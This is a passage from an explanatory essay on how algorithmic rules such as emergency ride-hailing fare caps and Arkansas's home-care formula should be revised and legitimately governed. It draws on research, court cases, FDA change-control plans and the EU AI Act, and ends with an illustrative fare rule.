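The gap is the distance between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of them, and *s* is the level of flattery, which runs from 0 for none towards 1. The 5 is the model's standard setting for how strongly a mismatch puts people off. With a gap of 0.5, the chance is about 29% without flattery and 78% when *s* is 0.8, even though the assistant is equally wrong about the person in both cases. The formula is an assumption of the model, not a finding about real users.

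### Proposals for systems that adapt to norms

Researchers have proposed better ways to adapt than counting complaints. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to follow simple rules in ordinary situations. When a rule no longer fits, as might happen with an "emergency vehicles only" sign once the emergency is over, the system would work out what the affected people would agree to. It could then save the answer as a new rule.

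They tested part of this idea by giving language models 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule was right, but in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models instructed to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Those instructed to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. Models instructed to choose between the two methods fell in between, and tended to save negotiation for the hard cases.

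The experiment shows that instructions can steer a model towards either more or less demanding moral reasoning. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's answers were fair, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based those for the hard cases on what a negotiation would produce. They also did not test whether a model can adapt to changing norms. The main difficulty for fares would be that simulated riders cannot reject a deal or point out that the simulation has misjudged them. Levine and colleagues do say that a system might need to consult real people again.

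A second proposal would give the competing interests separate representatives. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, recommend multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people with different values negotiate. They also argue that systems should judge their alignment with values over long periods, since people often make short-term compromises. Someone who cares about the environment might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by not driving at the weekend. By the same reasoning, one night of high fares does not necessarily mean that a company has abandoned fairness. Tzeng and Dignum admit, however, that it can be unclear when a temporary departure has become permanent.

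They argue for this approach in their paper but report no experiment. They also warn that checking such a system in the real world could take years, and that deciding how to combine people's values is a moral and political problem as well as a technical one. The two Brooklyn results are a small example of that problem.

The third line of research comes closest to working software. Computer scientists who study groups of interacting programs use "norm" for a rule that a system enforces on its members. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, give each norm four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline, and a sanction for breaking it. An emergency fare cap fits this form:

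- Condition: an official has declared an emergency.
- Prohibition: no fare above twice the ordinary level.
- Deadline: the emergency ends.
- Sanction: the company refunds the excess and pays a fine.

One component of the proposed system monitors whether members obey the norms and whether the system meets its objectives, and another revises norms that are not working. In one of the paper's examples, a 10-kilometre road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and the objective is that no car spends more than 35 minutes on it. A driver who obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so obeying the norm means missing the objective. Raising the limit to 20 km/h would allow drivers to finish in 30 minutes. Cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 could also help, because more drivers would then break the limit.

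The 2018 paper contains no experiments. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), the software learns while it runs how obeying each norm affects the objectives, and uses this to adjust the sanctions. The paper's two methods settled on a result faster in a traffic simulator than methods that did not use this information. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) presents a formal logic for reasoning about what happens when someone adds or changes such norms.

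This research shows that software can revise a rule to serve an objective people have given it, but not that it can discover from public debate what the objective should be. In the traffic example, the designer set the 35-minute limit. A ride-hailing company could use the same method to find the emergency cap that gets the most people home within an hour, but someone would first have to decide that this mattered more than keeping fares affordable.

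Frequent revision can disrupt the plans of programs as well as those of drivers. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) argues that long-lived systems will almost certainly need to revise their norms, but notes that changing an explicit norm affects every member at once. A program that began a plan under the old norm may break the new one halfway through.

### Automatic or manual?

The choice between automatic and manual adjustment depends on whether the system is applying a norm or revising one.

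| | Applying a norm automatically | Applying a norm manually | Revising a norm automatically | Revising a norm manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds after the trigger | Almost four hours in Brooklyn | As fast as complaints arrive | Months or years |
| Consistency | Like cases get the same treatment, and so do like mistakes | Depends on who is on duty and what they notice | Depends on who posts, and when | Officials can compare past decisions but may yield to pressure |
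| Reasons | The adopted rule | The adopted rule and the circumstances | A count or a score | Arguments that others can answer |
| Blame | Whoever set the rule and its trigger | The staff who acted or failed to act | Easy to shift to the software or the public | A named person or body |

Automation works well for applying a norm with a precise trigger, such as an official declaration of emergency, because the program does not have to wait for anyone to complain. Staff could lift a cap imposed because of a false alarm, though some riders might have waited longer for a car in the meantime. The case for automation is weaker when the trigger is a matter of judgement.

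When the norm itself needs revising, speed matters less and reasons matter more. A committee can explain why it rejected the majority's view, and critics can reply. A program can report 193 objections, but that number doesn't explain why 193 should be enough. People can also ask a committee to reconsider a decision without first finding out how a classifier labelled their posts.

In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) examined how public agencies might use algorithms that learn from each decision they make. They argue that mistakes may be easier to find and correct in a formal system than in officials' unrecorded judgements, if the system is transparent. But they warn against copying methods from online advertising, where feedback is quick. In public policy, feedback often arrives late or contains errors, and a system's own decisions can distort the data it learns from.

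Manual revision has sometimes been slow. The race adjustment in the kidney equation lasted more than 20 years under human supervision. A complaint counter would probably not have ended it sooner, because few patients could have known that the equation was delaying their entry to the queue. Software that compared outcomes between groups might have revealed the problem earlier, even if it could not change the rule.

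The Brooklyn commenter wanted a similar division of work, with an employee approving or rejecting unexpected surges. A company could use the same approach for revising the pricing rule. The software would collect objections, group them by argument and test how different caps would have worked on past nights. People would then decide whether to change the rule, having set in advance how far the software could move fares until they decided.

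## What makes an adjustment legitimate

People affected by a change to an algorithm can ask for a sensible new rule, someone with the right to make it, and a procedure that even the losers can respect. If a company's press officer, a state agency's software contractor and a committee of doctors each made the same change, the people affected might accept it from one of them and reject it from the others.

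### Four conditions for saying no

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied American health insurers that refused to pay for some treatments. Every insurer has to refuse something, and people disagree about what. Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a refusal fair to a patient who still thinks it is wrong. Their answer, which they called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

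1. Publicity: the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting a population's varied health needs with limited resources.
3. Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and there is a way to change it.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

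Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a drug because it adds two weeks of life on average and the same money would pay for 40 hip replacements. That reason is relevant, even to a patient who would give the two weeks more weight. It would not be a relevant reason that a rival manufacturer sponsors the insurer's annual conference.

These conditions suit changing rules because they make revision part of the procedure from the start. Publicity also helps. A transplant committee that has explained why it gives urgency 25 points can later say which of its reasons no longer holds. If it publishes only the number, patients cannot tell whether a new number reflects new evidence, a change in values or pressure from hospitals.

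The main criticism is that the conditions leave most of the decision open. Two committees could publish their reasons, hear appeals and submit to inspection, yet one could favour the sickest patients and the other those likely to live longest. The relevance condition also depends on who counts as fair-minded, which the body making the decision usually judges for itself. The conditions do not guarantee patients a vote either. Defenders can fairly reply that a procedure is useful because people who agree on the relevant reasons still weigh them differently, but this means that a rule can meet all four conditions and still be a poor one.

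### Who is entitled to decide

The four conditions cover how to decide much more than who may decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find a similar gap in research on automated decisions. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who holds a power from how the holder uses it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all concern its use. To show that good use is not enough, they imagine a skilled investor whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but has no right to take it over.

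Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that the question of legitimacy comes before that of fairness. A team that makes a scoring tool fairer without asking whether its owner should be scoring anyone tacitly endorses the owner's power. This is logically right, but it does not settle what to do first. If a formula is cutting disabled people's care, someone should correct it right away. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for this when they say that even apartheid South Africa could permissibly enforce its law against murder, although doing so did not make the regime legitimate.

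Public acceptance is not enough to make an adjustment legitimate either. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people become reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of daily life. As norms drift, riders who get used to a company's fares may therefore also get used to the company deciding what is fair.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three things that could entitle someone to run such a system. One is consent, which requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to have a reasonable alternative. Someone buying a cinema ticket can meet both conditions, but someone who needs a hospital bed rarely can.

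The second answer is public reason, which Reuben Binns applied to algorithms in 2018. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that power over people with different religions and philosophies must rest on reasons they could all reasonably accept, such as equal basic rights or uncontroversial science. Binns argues that such reasons give some common ground to an organisation and the people affected by its decisions when they disagree. Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls designed public reason for constitutional basics, and that it cannot resolve more detailed questions. It would rule out a transplant score that favoured members of one church, but it would not determine whether an emergency fare should be capped at two or three times the ordinary one.

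Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about the third answer, democratic authorisation, in which elected bodies decide who may hold a power and within what limits. Voters would not have to settle technical details. Legislators, for example, authorise insurers to sell policies and forbid them to discriminate, but do not set each premium. Wealthy people and companies have more influence over legislatures than others do, so this authorisation is never perfect. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that an imperfect vote can still confer some.

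They also assume that a power the law already grants needs no new authorisation. For example, a ride-hailing company that lawfully sets its own fares would not need a vote each time it changed them. But automation can create new powers, as when a contractor's software starts making choices that public officials used to make.

### How Arkansas changed its home-care hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people on low incomes live at home instead of in a nursing home. For years a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. In January 2016 the Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people by diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. Nurses could no longer use their own discretion to set the hours.

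Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. He had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that the new system cut this to 32, although his condition had not changed. His parents were his carers, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

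Almost half of the people in the programme also lost some services, as Smith (2022) noted in *Elder v. Gillespie*, a later federal appeals court opinion. Younger people could previously get up to 56 hours a week, while the algorithm limited most people to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Anyone at the old maximum would therefore lose more than 16 hours a week, unless they met special criteria such as depending on a breathing machine. The people who sued alleged that their own care had been cut by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

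The case was about how the department introduced the new hours, not whether they were fair. A formula can have advantages over nurses, who may give different hours to people with the same needs. But the plaintiffs argued that the department had broken the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to tell the public about a proposed rule and let people comment before adopting it. The department had published a proposal, but Brown and colleagues say it mentioned no change in the method for setting hours. They cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argues that software which settles general policy for large numbers of people is legally a rule, so an agency cannot avoid consultation by making the change in code.

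In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld a temporary order protecting seven plaintiffs. It held that the cuts threatened harm that money could not repair, that the plaintiffs would probably win, and that they did not have to go through the department's appeals first. The main ruling came on 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court found that the department had given inadequate public notice. He barred it from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule.

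### What happened after the ruling

Within the week, the department adopted an emergency rule that brought the algorithm back. State law allows such rules without public notice when there is "an imminent peril to the public health, safety or welfare". The department argued that Judge Griffen had created the peril by leaving it unable to assess anyone. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court.

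In April 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by 5 votes to 2. According to Justia's summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court reasoned that the department had not disobeyed the order because it had adopted the emergency rule under the law's provision for emergencies. In dissent, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department had offered no evidence of an emergency and had not shown that it had even asked federal officials whether it could use another method. The dissent identifies a real danger that an agency could skip consultation, lose in court as a result, and then claim urgency to skip consultation again.

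Meanwhile, the department had held the consultation, taking comments and holding five public hearings, and had adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it. By then, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their yearly assessment. Enforcing the procedure therefore harmed people too, although the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said the department could have gone back to letting nurses set the hours.

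Brown and colleagues write that continued public pressure led the legislature to force the department to abandon the approved algorithm, and a different method began in January 2019. They say the new system relies less on algorithms, but Smith's opinion describes nurses from a private company entering people's answers into a tool that still uses an algorithm to sort people into tiers. Within a few months, about 30 people had told De Liban's organisation, Legal Aid of Arkansas, that the new assessment had removed them from the programme.

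Two other cases show the limits of public notice of a rule. In 2016 a federal court had ordered the department to explain each cut to the person affected, in plain terms that referred to that person's health. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that Brant Fries, who invented the algorithm, found a fault in the state's software that had put one woman in a less severe group than she belonged in. A public hearing on the rule would probably have missed this fault, because the rule was sound on that point but the program applied it wrongly.

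The other case concerned people who appealed in time and so had a right to keep their care until a hearing. Three of them went without it for two or three months, which the department called a mistake. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023) says that the organisation told the department about the problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019. The case settled for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). A right of appeal does little for people who need care to get out of bed if that care stops before the hearing.

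Arkansas had all of Daniels and Sabin's conditions on paper, and courts eventually enforced them, but the algorithm had been in use for 28 months before Griffen's ruling. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that American public administration depends on a court-centred model of accountability that is no longer fit for purpose. The Arkansas case supports that view, since a court can usually act only after someone has suffered a loss and found a lawyer.

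### Approving a change in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Software that improves with new data might need such reviews constantly, so in December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA reviews them in advance, together with the original device.

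In its guidance for AI-enabled software, the FDA asks for three parts. The invented example here concerns software that checks brain scans for strokes.

| Part of the plan | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The particular changes, and whether staff or software will make them | Retrain the software on images from two new scanners |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how updates reach users | On unseen scans, find at least 92% of strokes and clear at least 88% of healthy patients |
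| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | Results may improve on new scanners but worsen on old ones, so test both |

If the retrained software finds 93% of strokes and clears 89% of healthy patients, the manufacturer can release it without a new review. If it finds 95% but clears only 80%, the manufacturer must keep the old version or seek a new review. Looking for tumours would also need a new review, because it would change the software's intended use. A significant change to the plan itself would generally need one too.

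Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must go through a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

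The FDA reviews a plan itself, while the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, but not systems that set ride-hailing fares. Even a formula like Arkansas's might not be covered, because the Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

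### When the change is a moral one

The stroke software already reflects somebody's value judgement that finding a few more strokes would not justify frightening many more healthy patients. The plan works because that judgement stays fixed while the software changes, and because doctors can find out independently of the software who really had a stroke.

Some changes to a fare rule resemble this, and others do not. These are invented examples for a rule that caps emergency fares at twice the ordinary level:

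| Proposed change | What could test it | Suitable for advance approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ordinary fare by 4% after drivers' costs rise | An official cost index | Yes |
| Extend the emergency area to streets where riders are stranded | Records of unanswered requests | Yes, up to a stated distance |
| Lower the cap to 1.5 if average waits stayed under 10 minutes in the last three emergencies | Waiting times | Yes, if the approving body has accepted that trade-off |
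| Raise the cap to 3 because people no longer object to high fares | Surveys, which the company's own prices may have influenced | No |
| Put nurses ahead of other riders | No measurement can settle it | No |

The third row shows that advance approval can cover a change with moral consequences, provided that someone with the authority to do so has already decided how to trade one value against another. In the fourth row, the trade-off itself changes, and setting a pass mark such as 60% support in a survey would only hide the moral decision inside the plan.

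In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call decisions of this kind the "non-delegable core" of government. They argue that exercising public authority includes being answerable for it, so someone must be answerable however good the software becomes. They also warn that legitimacy without the practical ability to act is "institutional impotence". For example, a city has little control over the fares if it approves a company's change plan but has nobody who can read the company's test results.

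### Governing prices, and keeping secrets

Nunan and Di Domenico (2022), in *Value creation in an algorithmic world*, propose a governance model for prices that algorithms change automatically. They argue that ethical oversight has to apply to the choice of algorithms, because automation moves managers' attention there from the choice of prices. Their model treats customers as stakeholders who can act, and it combines equity theory with stakeholder theory. According to equity theory, people judge a deal partly by comparing it with what others in the same position get. According to stakeholder theory, a company should consider everyone its decisions affect, as well as its shareholders. Together, these theories imply that customers should be able to compare prices and respond, individually or as a group, when they find them unfair. Technical features that prevent this, as Instacart's hidden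 price tests did, are an ethical problem.

The model is useful for deciding whom a company should listen to, but less so for deciding who has the final say, because it is designed for managers and is partly meant to reduce customers' negative perceptions. Nunan and Di Domenico cite evidence that even an illusion of control over prices can reduce those perceptions. In Stone and Mittelstadt's terms, such an illusion might make a pricing system look legitimate when it isn't.

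Customers and patients can challenge a rule only if they can see it, but companies have reason to hide it, since competitors may copy it and users may exploit it. Both concerns came up in Idaho, where a formula set the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities. The state refused to release an interview booklet that supplied data for the formula. It argued that the booklet's private owner would lose money if people copied it and learned to adjust their answers. A federal court required the state to show people every part they needed to challenge a cut, under an order limiting further disclosure.

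Openness mattered there because the formula was flawed. The state had built it from only 733 of 3,512 records, the ones it considered complete and reliable, and had not updated it every year as it should have. The court found the results so arbitrary that they violated the constitution. But Brown and colleagues point out that protective orders help only people who are already suing. They advise states to settle access when they sign a vendor contract.

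With fares, the risk of gaming depends on who controls the input. Riders cannot fake a governor's declaration of emergency, so publishing that trigger is safe. But the company controls its ordinary fares. If the cap is twice the ordinary fare, raising a $20 fare to $22 as a hurricane approaches lifts the cap from $40 to $44. The rule can prevent this by using the fare from 30 days earlier. A company could reasonably keep its fraud-detection methods secret and show its demand forecasts only to an auditor, but it has no good reason to hide the cap.

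### A worked emergency fare rule

The following specification is an illustration that no company or city has adopted. Its numbers are placeholders for choices that someone would have to defend.

| Element | Illustrative rule | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official declares an emergency, or the company's duty manager finds that an event threatens lives in a defined area | Relevance: the reason is danger, not bad publicity |
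| Who may invoke it | Software applies an official declaration within five minutes. The duty manager may act alone for up to six hours. | Entitlement: named people with limited powers |
| Limits | Riders pay at most twice the ordinary fare of 30 days earlier. Drivers earn as if the fare were up to three times that level, at the company's expense. | Relevance: affordable fares, with a reason for drivers to work |
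| Notice | The app shows riders and drivers the area, the cap, the reason and the start time. The full rule is always public. | Publicity |
| Log | The company records who acted and when, with every fare, wait and unanswered request, and keeps the records for three years for an outside auditor | Enforcement |
| Refunds | Riders automatically get back anything above the cap, counted from the start of the event. An independent person hears disputes. | Appeal |
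| Expiry | The cap ends with the declaration, or after six hours if the manager invoked it. The whole rule lapses after two years unless the city renews it. | Revision |
| Review | The company publishes results within 60 days. Riders and drivers comment, and only the city may raise the cap. | Revision and entitlement |

Suppose an attack happens at 8:00 and the duty manager invokes the rule at 8:30. A rider who paid $80 at 8:15 for a trip that ordinarily costs $20 automatically gets $40 back. If 400 people overpaid by an average of $25 in that half-hour, the company owes $10,000, and each extra minute of delay would cost it about $333. If refunds covered only fares charged after the manager acted, the company would make more money the longer it delayed.

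The manager's power covers events like the Brooklyn shooting, but a manager can also use it in a false alarm. Riders should then keep the lower fare, and the log would show whether one manager was making the mistake repeatedly. The six-hour limit is meant to prevent the opposite error, keeping a popular cap after the danger has passed and making riders wait longer for cars without good reason. The network that allocates organs similarly makes its emergency rules expire within a year.

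The company's duty to top up drivers' pay is the most debatable element. It protects the supply of rides, but a small company that could not afford it might stop operating in emergencies. A city could make the top-up optional for small companies or pay for it from public funds, as it would for emergency buses.

### What a company owes and what a public body owes

Daniels and Sabin wrote for insurers, many of them private, so their conditions can apply to companies as well as governments. But they had in mind companies whose refusals could harm people's health. The duties should therefore grow with what people stand to lose, as well as with how hard it is to go elsewhere.

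| Duty | Company with real competitors | Dominant platform | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rule | Emergency limits, and any use of personal data | All limits, and the main factors behind prices | The whole rule, its weights and the reasons for them |
| Give relevant reasons | Any lawful business reason, except in emergencies | Reasons that users could accept for the limits | Reasons that serve the purpose set by law |
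| Hear appeals | Refunds for breaking its own rule | An independent decision | A hearing before a person loses a vital benefit |
| Consult before changing the rule | Optional | Advance notice and comment on changes to limits | Required |
| Accept outside enforcement | Consumer law | Regular audits by a regulator | Courts, auditors and the legislature |
| Have democratic authorisation | General law is enough | Needed for binding limits | Needed for the rule's aim and for who applies it |

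Every company should at least keep its promises, refund people when it breaks them and name someone who is responsible for the rule. These duties cost little and reveal no trade secrets. Legally requiring companies to consult the public before every price change would go too far, because it would delay price cuts as well as increases and warn competitors of both.

Some duties belong only to public bodies because of what they control. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must give people reasons and a hearing before it stops welfare payments they need to live on. An Arkansas resident who depends on state-funded care cannot switch to another state agency. The state therefore has to consult people before changing the rule, explain each person's result, and continue the care during an appeal. Hiring a contractor should not weaken these duties. The state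 should not use a contractor's software to make decisions that the contractor will not let it explain.

A company that has no effective competitors during an emergency should meet the standards for a dominant platform until the emergency ends.
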